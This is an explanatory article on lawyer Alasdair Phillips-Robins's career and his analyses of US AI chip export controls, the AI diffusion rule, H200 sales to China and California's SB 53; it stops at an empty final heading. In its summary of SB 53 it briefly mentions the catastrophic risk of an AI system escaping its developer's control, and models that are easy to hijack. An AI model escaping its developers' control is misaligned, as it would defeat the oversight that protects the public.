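# Alasdair Phillips-Robins: career and views on AI chip export policy

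## Who is Alasdair Phillips-Robins, and how did he come to work on AI export policy?

Alasdair Phillips-Robins is a lawyer and policy researcher who writes about which countries should be able to buy advanced AI chips from American companies, and on what terms. From 2023 to 2025 he was a senior policy advisor to Gina Raimondo, President Joe Biden's Secretary of Commerce. He then became a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, where he published much of his work on chips. By November 2026 he had moved to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

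His arguments get attention largely because he worked at the Commerce Department. The department includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces controls on exports with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. Phillips-Robins covered AI, semiconductors and export controls for Raimondo, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Alasdair Phillips-Robins* page, so he saw chip policy from the office that oversees the bureau. That experience gives his account of how licensing works some authority, but reading him also calls for a little care because he later assessed some policies of the administration he had served.

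### The vocabulary of chip controls

An export control is a legal restriction on sending specified goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. It is not always a ban, because a company can apply to BIS for a licence to sell a controlled chip abroad. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) explained that the Commerce Department can limit the number of chips a licence covers, set an expiry date, attach other conditions, and revoke the licence later. The State, Energy and Defense Departments also have a say in approvals. A government can therefore announce that it will allow sales and still let very few chips leave the country, a possibility that is important in his later writing.

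Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI systems, measured as the number of chips weighted by their performance. Developers need it to train new models, serve customers and run experiments. Phillips-Robins noted that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research. A country's chips vary in make and age, so analysts often convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total performance. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform half as well as an H100 count as 50,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data.

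Model weights are the numerical parameters of a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Because weights are digital files, they can cross a border without any shipment of hardware. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted all countries into three groups for exports of advanced chips, and would have extended controls to weights as well. The Trump administration has also restricted AI chip exports to China, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*.

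### Education and early career

Phillips-Robins studied history at Cambridge, where he took a BA, and spent the 2015–16 academic year at Rice University as its C.D. Broad Fellow. He worked as an associate editor at *Foreign Affairs*, an American magazine on international politics, and as a consultant at a firm in London. His Carnegie biography doesn't include the dates of those two jobs or the name of the firm.

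He then studied at Yale Law School for a JD, the standard professional law degree in the United States. A footnote in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and International Law* (Hathaway, Lim and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote as a student, lists him in the class of 2022. The degree normally takes three years, so he probably started in 2019 and most likely did his editing and consulting work between Rice and Yale. While at Yale, he held a Hansell fellowship at the Center for Global Legal Challenges and belonged to the Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic, according to Just Security's *Alasdair Phillips-Robins* page.

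After law school, Phillips-Robins clerked for Judge William J. Nardini of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. He went from there to the Commerce Department in 2023.

A secretary's policy advisor follows a set of issues for the secretary, prepares her for meetings and decisions, and works with the bureaus and other agencies on those issues. The advisor does not issue regulations, so the department's decisions in those years are poor evidence of Phillips-Robins's own views. His signed writing is much better evidence.

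### Legal writing before the Commerce job

His traceable publications from law school are about the pandemic and catastrophic risk, not chips. Four appeared in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. He wrote three of them with Oona Hathaway, a professor of international law at Yale, for a series on COVID-19: *Vaccine Theft, Disinformation, the Law Governing Cyber Operations* (4 December 2020), *WHO's Pandemic Response and the International Health Regulations* (8 December) and *Reforming the World Health Organization* (11 December). He wrote the fourth, *A Pandemic Isn't the Only Kind of "Catastrophic Risk"* (15 June 2021), with Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy. Winter-Levy later co-wrote work on AI exports with him at Carnegie.

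The article on vaccine theft, part of Just Security's *COVID-19 and International Law Series*, best shows how he and Hathaway worked through a legal problem. British, American and Canadian intelligence agencies had accused Russia of trying to steal vaccine research, and Russian groups were spreading false stories about vaccines. They considered whether a government that does such things breaks international law. They tested the known incidents against three possible rules and concluded that it probably does not.

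They began with the United Nations Charter's prohibition on the use of force. They favoured a test under which a cyber operation counts as force if it causes physical destruction comparable to that of a conventional attack. Copying research data causes no such destruction. They thought that even a hack that considerably delayed a vaccine would probably not count, because its link to later deaths would be too weak. Destroying stocks of an approved vaccine might count as force.

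The principle of non-intervention is easier to violate. It forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, and Hathaway and Phillips-Robins accepted that a pandemic response is such a matter. They argued that stealing data still does not violate the principle, because a state whose laboratories have been spied on can continue its policy. They cited how governments had behaved as support. Britain accused Russia of breaking international law over cyberattacks that disrupted transport in Ukraine. It treated the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, which locked patient records in its own National Health Service, as a crime, because the attackers seemed to want money rather than a change of policy. On this view, hackers who wiped research data or interfered with vaccine distribution might violate the principle.

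The real dispute was over sovereignty. The legal scholars Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt hold that sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right, and that any cyber operation that harms health in another state violates it. Finland, the Netherlands and some other states accept such a rule, while Britain rejects it and the United States has been sceptical. Hathaway and Phillips-Robins sided with Britain. They argued that such a rule would make most electronic spying illegal, though international law is widely thought not to prohibit espionage. It could also help Russia claim that foreign human rights groups violate its sovereignty. Some commentators had proposed exempting trivial intrusions, but there was no agreement on which intrusions count as trivial.

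Finally, they argued that a customary rule needs widespread and consistent state practice, and that open disagreement among states shows there is no such rule yet. This is persuasive about the law as it stood in 2020, but it does not settle what the law should be. They regarded the gaps as a problem and hoped the pandemic would push governments to agree on clearer rules. Even so, the thefts almost certainly broke American statutes, including the Economic Espionage Act. The article is indirectly relevant to export policy. If international law offers a state so little protection against the theft of its technology, the state has to rely on its own laws and bargaining power, and export controls draw on both.

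Hathaway, Phillips-Robins and two other Yale-trained lawyers, Preston Lim and Mark Stevens, expanded the series into the article that the *Cornell International Law Journal* published in March 2022. It covers the law of armed conflict, human rights law, refugee and immigration law, cyber law and the rules of the World Health Organization. The four argued that many governments had violated their obligations in ways that made the pandemic worse for vulnerable people, for instance when Greek officials turned back boats of asylum seekers. They proposed a UN coordinator for the non-health side of a pandemic, changes to the International Health Regulations, and better disease surveillance.

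They also wanted states to develop tools of "outcasting", which means enforcing rules by denying violators the benefits of cooperation, in this case vaccines, technical expertise and funding. An export licence can serve a similar purpose when a government makes access to a product depend on how the buyer behaves. But the article doesn't apply the idea to chips, and he was one of four authors, so it is weak evidence of where his later views came from. According to the public record, his job with Raimondo brought him into export policy.

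### Carnegie and the California AI law

Phillips-Robins was publishing at Carnegie by 8 May 2025, when he and Winter-Levy assessed the AI diffusion rule (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy 2025). He was a fellow in its Technology and International Affairs Program, where he researched emerging technology and national security. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so his articles represent only his and his co-authors' views. Most of the articles are about chip sales to China or the position of allied and middle-ranking countries. He also wrote *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* for the online publication AI Frontiers, and he has a contributor page at Lawfare, a site on national security law.

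A smaller part of his Carnegie work dealt with domestic regulation of AI developers. In October 2025, he and Scott Singer, another Carnegie fellow, explained California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the act the month before, after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote that most of the law applies only when a company has annual revenue above $500 million and a model took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train.

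Such companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for and guard against catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through specific causes such as AI-assisted weapons or a system that escapes its developer's control. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days, or immediately if lives are in imminent danger. False statements or missed reports can bring fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

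Singer and Phillips-Robins thought the law could become a template for other states and perhaps for Congress, but pointed out weaknesses. A threshold based on training compute can miss risky models. The Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The bar for reporting incidents was higher than in earlier drafts, which saves companies some work but may leave governments knowing less about future harms. Legislators had also dropped a requirement for outside audits before the bill passed.

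Phillips-Robins returned to SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a long report by thirteen authors that Carnegie published on 10 November 2026 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Singer was the lead writer and Phillips-Robins belonged to the writing group, so the recommendations cannot be credited to him individually. The report argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but that waiting may leave society exposed. It therefore proposes treating the law partly as a way to produce evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

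How well this works depends on choices California makes early on. Singer, Bateman and colleagues single out which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the published frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. They recommend that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that speeds up its own development by fully automating AI research. The first recommendation seems the most necessary. The law does not require audits, so officials who cannot assess a model themselves, or call on someone independent who can, would have little beyond the company's own word.

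### Departure from Carnegie

The Carnegie Endowment now lists Phillips-Robins as a former fellow. He had left by 10 November 2026, when the report on SB 53 came out, but the exact date does not appear to be public. According to an author's note in *Trust but Verify*, he worked on the report while at Carnegie, and his next post was at Coefficient Giving.

Phillips-Robins's title and duties at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, do not appear to be public either. The organisation was expanding its American policy work in the months before the report appeared. In July 2026 it announced, in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, that Watney was hiring a team to work on US AI policy, while a separate team under Luke Muehlhauser would concentrate on AI governance and international policy. Watney had co-founded the Institute for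 Progress, the think tank whose estimate of Chinese demand for chips Phillips-Robins had used in his December 2025 article. Phillips-Robins's background would suit either team, but nothing published shows which one he joined, if either.

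## What did he work on at the Commerce Department, and how did he later judge its global AI chip rule?

Phillips-Robins worked on AI, semiconductors, export controls, and other emerging technology and international issues in Raimondo's office, according to his Carnegie biography. During those years the Commerce Department expanded chip restrictions aimed mainly at China into rules for almost every country. The public record shows that he worked in the secretary's office while officials wrote those rules, but not which provisions he drafted, supported or opposed.

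The department had started in October 2022, when it required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia responded with two modified chips, the A800 and H800, that it could still sell there. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, later acknowledged that officials had set the technical limits wrongly. He was speaking in January 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*. The main chip controls that followed were:

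- **October 2023:** BIS changed the technical test so that it caught the A800 and H800, and extended the licence requirement to more countries. It also required licences for sales to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated.
- **October 2024:** BIS let data centres in some of the countries that needed licences apply for approval in advance, in return for security conditions.
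- **December 2024:** BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI chips, and more of the equipment and software for making chips.
- **January 2025:** BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, and two days later a rule that made chip factories check their customers more carefully.

Phillips-Robins started at Commerce in 2023, but the month isn't public, so he may have arrived too late to work on the October 2023 rule. Even Secretary Raimondo did not get everything she wanted in it. Noah Berman and Eliot Chen reported in The Wire China, a news site on China's economy, that her department had proposed letting Nvidia keep selling a chip roughly equal to the A800. The White House and three other departments refused, according to one of their anonymous sources.

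### How officials review a licence

The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments can each vote to deny an individual licence application or ask for conditions. If an order is large or complicated, officials may ask the company for more information several times and then argue among themselves about the merits. If the departments' staff cannot agree, the dispute goes to increasingly senior officials and could in theory reach the president.

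This procedure suits a modest number of important cases, but BIS had trouble handling more. Estevez said that the bureau's budget had been essentially flat since 2010, apart from money for one new office, while licensing work had at least doubled. Its computers were so old that staff had to search by hand to find which licences a blacklisted company had received. With so few reviewers, a rule that covered the whole world had to let most orders through without individual review.

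### How the AI diffusion rule worked

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but made large exceptions. Earlier rules had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from China and a few other places, while this one focused on large numbers of chips anywhere, because developers need large clusters to train the most advanced models. BIS reasoned that every export carries some risk of theft or diversion, but that American companies need data centres abroad and foreign companies would find useful applications of their own.

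Buyers in eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS kept its existing strict controls on China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. Every other country fell into a middle group, where BIS treated orders differently depending on their size and the buyer's security.

BIS set the size limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, for small orders, allows each final recipient 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Estevez said a bank building its own server farm, for example, would not need a licence.

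Only larger orders counted towards a national cap. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, put the cap at 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double it by giving the United States certain assurances in a government agreement. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in the first year would have to wait.

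Companies could exceed the caps if they earned trusted status by meeting security standards and reporting requirements. A company from the middle group could build up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, according to Barath Harithas in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The big American cloud providers could build in many countries under a single approval. They had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 25 percent in the middle group, with no more than 7 percent in any one country there. A provider with a million H100-equivalents could install 250,000 across the group, but only 70,000 in India.

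The controls on model weights applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Companies could not store these weights in arms-embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could receive them without a licence, and they had to follow strict security rules. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet.

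### The case for repairing the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. A week before that date, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, considered what should replace it. They judged each approach by three goals that one of them had set out in earlier work. Control means keeping the most powerful AI systems in the United States and a few trusted countries, promotion means selling American AI products abroad, and leverage means using access to chips to win concessions from other governments. These goals often conflict, because Washington loses a market when it refuses to sell to a country but has nothing left to bargain with if it sells without limit.

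The two thought the Biden rule was a reasonable compromise that contained several mistakes. It is no surprise that a former Commerce official would defend the basic structure of a Commerce rule, but the criticisms were specific. They recommended keeping country tiers and making five changes:

| Subject | Biden rule | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured countries | 18 close allies | Add Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU |
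| Moving up | No stated route into the favoured group | Tell governments that an attractive offer could move them up |
| Sales without a licence | About 1,700 H100-equivalents per company per year | About 300, doubling each year for three years |
| National caps | 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025–27, or twice that with a government agreement | A higher cap for India, and more through an agreement |
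| Trusted cloud companies | At most 7 percent of AI compute in one middle-group country and 25 percent across the group | Drop the 7 percent limit but keep overall limits |

The change to licence-free sales was meant to stop buyers from splitting a large purchase among shell companies. Under the Biden threshold of 1,700 chips a year per company, ten shell companies could obtain 17,000 without a licence. Under a threshold of 300, they could obtain 3,000, and a smuggler who still wanted 17,000 would need 57 companies. The lower threshold makes this evasion harder but does not prevent it. The tighter limit would also have been temporary, since three doublings would raise it from 300 to 2,400, above the Biden threshold. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted the increases because chips keep getting faster, so ordinary small buyers need a higher limit each year.

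Dropping the 7 percent limit is riskier. The cloud provider with a million H100-equivalents could then put all 250,000 of its middle-group chips in one country. The two argued that the 7 percent limit added little to security, because the provider already had to meet strict standards and stay within the overall limit. That is plausible for smuggling, but less so for the risk that a government would seize the data centres or use them to pressure Washington, since concentrating the chips in one country increases both risks.

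### Why they rejected the other options

One alternative was to seek an American monopoly by requiring licences for exports to every country, including allies, and refusing most of them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this would slow American companies. The United States was struggling to supply enough electricity for new data centres, while Australia, Canada and Norway had power to spare. Cloud companies also need to build near their foreign customers, partly because some countries require data to stay within their borders. The most serious danger was that angry allies would stop helping with the controls on China. Japan and the Netherlands make much of the machinery that advanced chip factories need, and if they relaxed their own restrictions, Chinese chipmakers could catch up quickly.

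The administration could also repeal the rule without replacing it. The two were fairly relaxed about returning to the rules before January 2025, when chip exports to the Gulf states and Central Asia still needed licences, and called this "far from the worst outcome". But they expected smuggling to continue. Washington had tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because chips were reaching China from there, and smugglers had since appeared in Southeast Asia. Controls on Southeast Asia would probably push them to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. Removing all limits outside the arms-embargoed countries would be worse, because data centres would move to countries that offered subsidies and cheap labour but did not share American interests.

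The last alternative was to bargain with each country separately. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy approved of hard bargaining in particular cases, such as asking India to act against chip smuggling, but objected to making it the whole policy. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and the State and Commerce Departments could not negotiate dozens at once. The departments might also misjudge what the chips were worth and trade them for something minor, such as larger purchases of American soybeans. And if every country needed a licence until it had a deal, four departments would have to review thousands of applications with no general policy to guide them, which the two called "a recipe for exporting nothing at all".

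This warning about capacity soon looked sound. The Wire China reported that by September 2025 BIS had lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences, and tens of thousands of applications were waiting. The backlog shows how little spare capacity the system had, but it doesn't prove that bilateral deals alone would have overwhelmed it, because staff cuts and resignations were a large part of the cause.

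### The argument against tiers and caps

Harithas made a more fundamental criticism, which applies to any system that ranks countries and limits most of them. He doubted that ambitious governments would accept a permanent place behind the leaders. Few could have built the most advanced models anyway, but he thought they would resent being forbidden to try far more than being unable to succeed. He expected them to drift away slowly, by designing adequate chips of their own and building on openly published models, rather than rebel openly or join a Chinese bloc. China supplied more of those models than any other country, so a rule meant to protect the American lead could help China.

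Harithas also argued that the caps would tighten over time. He calculated that a country's 50,000 H100s would equal only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Those 13,200 chips would do as much computing as the 50,000, so the country would lose nothing in absolute terms. But it would fall behind the United States and the allies, whose totals had no ceiling, and BIS intended much of that gap.

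Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy partly answered Harithas in their article, though not by name. They pointed out that most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, so the cap left room for ordinary commercial use in most countries. They wanted to move the most aggrieved partners into the favoured group and give India more. They hoped that giving countries a way to move up would weaken the impression that Washington meant to shut out poorer countries permanently.

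Harithas recommended something similar, with an intermediate tier and caps that officials would review every year. The main difference is that he wanted clear requirements for moving up a tier, while Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred to leave them vague so that Washington could keep its bargaining power. Harithas has the stronger argument, because a government deciding whether to spend billions on American chips needs to know what it will get in return, and a vague offer gives it a reason to look for other suppliers.

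Other analysts wanted to rely less on limits. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, argued in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that too much restriction would alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. It favoured partnerships to bring American data centres and applications to more countries. But it shared the diffusion rule's central aim of keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies.

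### What happened to the rule

On 13 May 2025, five days after the article appeared, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the new requirements and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The notice and the replacement both took a year and a half. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the exception for allies was still in the federal regulations on 7 August 2026. In the meantime, the administration made separate deals with Gulf governments, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case.

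The long gap also caused confusion about older rules. Quartz (2026) described concerns that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy advanced Nvidia chips without licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance to settle the matter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that companies headquartered in China had needed licences since 2023 wherever they operated, and that the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule had not changed this.

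A new rule finally took effect on 19 November 2026. It removed most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for arms-embargoed countries and for the groups it had added in 2023, and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt from the extension. Other countries no longer face national caps.

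Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had predicted something close to this, including the spread of controls from Southeast Asia to Latin America. This supports their view that controls on one set of countries lead to controls on another. It is weaker evidence for their preferred solution, since nobody knows how much smuggling a revised tier system would have stopped.

The new rule also deals with a problem their article largely left aside, which is that a Chinese company can rent computing power in a foreign data centre without owning a chip. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that since 2009 BIS had not treated such rentals as exports. They were already happening on a large scale, and Harithas had reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity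 in Malaysia by 2027.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them. Operators already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. BIS did not write the rule itself. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy.

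## What did he argue about selling AI chips to China?

Phillips-Robins argued that selling advanced AI chips to China made little strategic sense, but that the United States could limit the damage by selling only a small number. He made this case in two articles, in December 2025 and April 2026, after President Donald Trump loosened controls that the Commerce Department had tightened while Phillips-Robins worked there.

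### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200, a Hopper-generation chip released in March 2024, was less powerful than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips but about 30 percent more powerful than the best Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027. According to JD Supra, the offer also covered a similar AMD chip, the MI325X, in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government.

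BIS carried out the decision in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously started from a presumption that they would refuse licences for such chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now consider each application case by case if the chip falls below set limits on processing power and memory speed. The exporter must also certify that:

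- its total shipments of that product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before export.

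The testing requirement also helps the government collect its fee. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so a chip that goes to an American laboratory on its way to China is imported into the United States, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff on it. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, suggested that this might be a way around the constitutional limits on taxing exports.

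CNAS also calculated how many chips the volume cap would allow. It estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85 percent of them, or 1.7 million, to American customers. The cap would allow half that number, 850,000, and AMD's chips would bring the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. That was more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. If officials licensed every type of chip below the technical limits, the total could reach 2.3 million.

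### Why he thought numbers mattered more than the model

Phillips-Robins published *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* on 12 December, before the rule existed. He thought the number of chips China could accumulate mattered far more than which chips it got, because training the largest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The advantage also compounds, since more chips lead to better products, which bring in money for more research. Most of the public argument was instead about whether the H200 was too good a chip to sell.

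The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) supports him on this point. It found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used Hopper chips. A Chinese company could build a training cluster as capable as an American one by buying more H200s, at roughly 50 percent extra cost. Limiting sales to older chips is therefore a weak safeguard if the buyer can have as many as it wants.

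Drawing on the institute's work, Phillips-Robins wrote that China would probably buy more than two million H200s in a year if nothing stopped it, and that this would cut the American lead in installed AI compute from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. If the administration approved only a couple of hundred thousand, he argued, the United States would probably keep a large advantage.

The institute published different figures. It estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much compute as China with no exports and no smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unlimited H200 sales. More importantly, these ratios cover only chips produced in 2026, while Phillips-Robins described them as ratios of all the chips each country had installed. One year's sales change the overall ratio less because both countries already have chips. For example, if the United States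 started the year with 100 units of compute and China with 10, and the United States added another 100, a ratio of 1.2 to 1 in new chips would mean that China added about 83. The totals would then be 200 and 93, a lead of a little over 2 to 1 rather than 1.2 to 1. His lower figure therefore overstates how far the lead could fall in one year, though the loss would still be severe and his argument still holds.

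He expected the administration to sell relatively few chips. Trump had spoken of "approved" customers, which suggested that Washington would still require licences and could therefore control the volume of sales. The Commerce Department could hold back each approval until Beijing made concessions on other issues, such as rare earth shipments. Four departments would have to agree on the licences, Congress might object, and any new dispute with China would give officials a reason to pause. He also pointed to the slow delivery of chips that Trump had promised to the Gulf states. Beijing might cause delays too. The *Financial Times* had reported that China's Ministry of State Security was considering making buyers explain why Huawei's products would not meet their needs.

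Phillips-Robins also thought small sales would add less to China's compute than the total capacity of the chips sold. Chinese companies were already smuggling Nvidia chips and renting them in data centres abroad, so he thought many of the first few hundred thousand H200s would replace chips they would have obtained anyway. He did not think it mattered much which Chinese companies Washington approved, since the US would struggle to stop chips changing hands inside China.

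### The cost to alliances

Phillips-Robins argued that even small sales would harm US diplomacy. For years, Washington had asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up Chinese business and accept Beijing's anger, on the grounds that controls were vital to everyone's security. He expected these governments to ask why they should keep making those sacrifices if the United States now profited from selling chips to China.

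The administration hoped that Nvidia would take customers from Huawei, depriving it of the revenue and experience it needed to improve. Phillips-Robins doubted this, because Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls and would make companies keep buying from Huawei. He thought the plan would work best if China also found it harder to buy chipmaking machines, and he endorsed a proposal from the House Select Committee on China to bar all sales there of immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on advanced chips. But the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government might well refuse to tighten its controls for an administration that had just loosened its own.

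Trump also seemed to have received nothing in return for the chips. He had agreed a trade truce with President Xi Jinping in October without offering them, and Phillips-Robins saw little sense in giving them away six weeks later.

### A ratio instead of a ban

By the spring of 2026, the administration had decided to sell AI chips to China. Phillips-Robins wrote *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) with Noah Tan, a junior fellow at Carnegie who worked on AI supply chains. They took the decision as given and asked how to make the sales safer. Their proposal therefore shows what Phillips-Robins would accept under a government committed to exports, rather than the policy he would choose himself.

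The two wanted officials to manage the relative compute advantage, the ratio of total US to total Chinese AI compute. They estimated it at roughly 10 to 1, and probably between 9 and 12 to 1. Before 2022, American governments were usually content to stay one or two generations ahead in important technologies. The Biden administration then sought the largest lead possible. The Trump administration returned to the older approach and reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best.

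Phillips-Robins and Tan objected that Nvidia was improving its chips faster than Huawei, so a chip 18 months behind Nvidia's best could still be far ahead of anything made in China, and China would get better chips as Nvidia's improved. They proposed selling only chips that matched the best ones China could produce in commercial quantities. American companies could then compete with Huawei for Chinese customers without giving China the benefits of faster American progress. Prototypes would not count, so Chinese companies could not raise the limit by building a few exceptional chips.

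Applied strictly, this test would have ruled out the H200, which was about 32 percent more powerful than the 910C and had 50 percent more memory bandwidth. Phillips-Robins and Tan did not draw that conclusion, but it makes their proposal stricter than its accommodating tone suggests. The test also gives more weight to the choice of chip, which Phillips-Robins had treated as secondary in December.

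They also wanted to limit total sales so that the overall ratio stayed at about 8 or 9 to 1. They thought the January rule's cap was a step in the right direction but too generous, and wrote that it could allow as many as two million sales. That looks too high for H200s alone, since American customers would need to have bought four million, twice as many as CNAS thought Nvidia had sold worldwide. The figure is closer to CNAS's estimate for all eligible chips.

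If the United States had 100 units of compute and China had 10, a minimum ratio of American to Chinese compute of 8 to 1 would cap China at 100 ÷ 8, or 12.5 units, leaving room for 2.5 units of exports. A minimum of 9 to 1 would leave room for only 1.1. Chips that China makes or smuggles in would also count toward the cap, so legal sales would have to shrink if Huawei produced more.

The American stock of compute grows quickly, and the room for exports grows with it. CNAS estimated that US compute had historically grown about threefold a year. If 100 units became 300, the same floor would let China hold 37.5 units instead of 12.5. A ratio protects American companies' competitive position better than it limits what the Chinese military can do. The relative American lead would be unchanged, but China would have three times as much compute for military systems and intelligence analysis, both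 of which Phillips-Robins and Tan listed among the dangers.

### Moolenaar's stricter test

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House China committee, had already proposed a similar plan in an August 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He wanted to sell only chips that were at most marginally better than those China could make at scale, and to cap China's total compute at 10 percent of the American total. If the American lead fell below 10 to 1, sales would stop until it recovered.

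Moolenaar was slightly more permissive about chip quality than Phillips-Robins and Tan, who wanted exported chips only to match China's, but he was stricter about the total. With stocks of 100 and 10, his test allows no exports. He also proposed applying the same technical limit to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. Phillips-Robins and Tan defined a country's compute by the chips it holds, which leaves out what its companies rent abroad.

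### How to measure China's compute

Either version requires the government to know how much compute China has, and estimates vary widely. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. If the chips were all 910Cs, the 600,000-chip difference would equal roughly 450,000 H200s, or half of what CNAS thought the January rule would allow. Officials would also have to estimate smuggling, legal imports and how long chips last.

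Even the range that Phillips-Robins and Tan gave for the current ratio makes a large difference to the result. The table shows how many units of exports each floor would allow if the United States had 100 units of compute:

| Minimum ratio | If the true ratio is 12 to 1 | If it is 10 to 1 | If it is 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 9 to 1 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 10 to 1 (Moolenaar) | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

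Under a floor of 8 to 1, the permitted exports could be 1.4 units or three times that, depending on whose estimate officials believed.

Moolenaar wanted the intelligence agencies to assess China's chip capacity every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan objected that the agencies were not set up for commercial research, and that one wrong estimate would lead officials to approve or block a whole year of orders. The effects would last beyond that year because chips stay in use for longer. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that reached China before the rules tightened in 2023. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggested combining intelligence with industry sources.

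Some error is unavoidable, so officials have to decide which kind they would rather make. Phillips-Robins and Tan said a government more worried about Chinese progress should choose a conservative ratio, and one more worried about harming American companies should allow more sales. They did not say which they would choose. Their point about how long chips last is a reason for caution, because Washington can approve more chips next year but cannot get back those already sold.

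### Those who would sell no H200s

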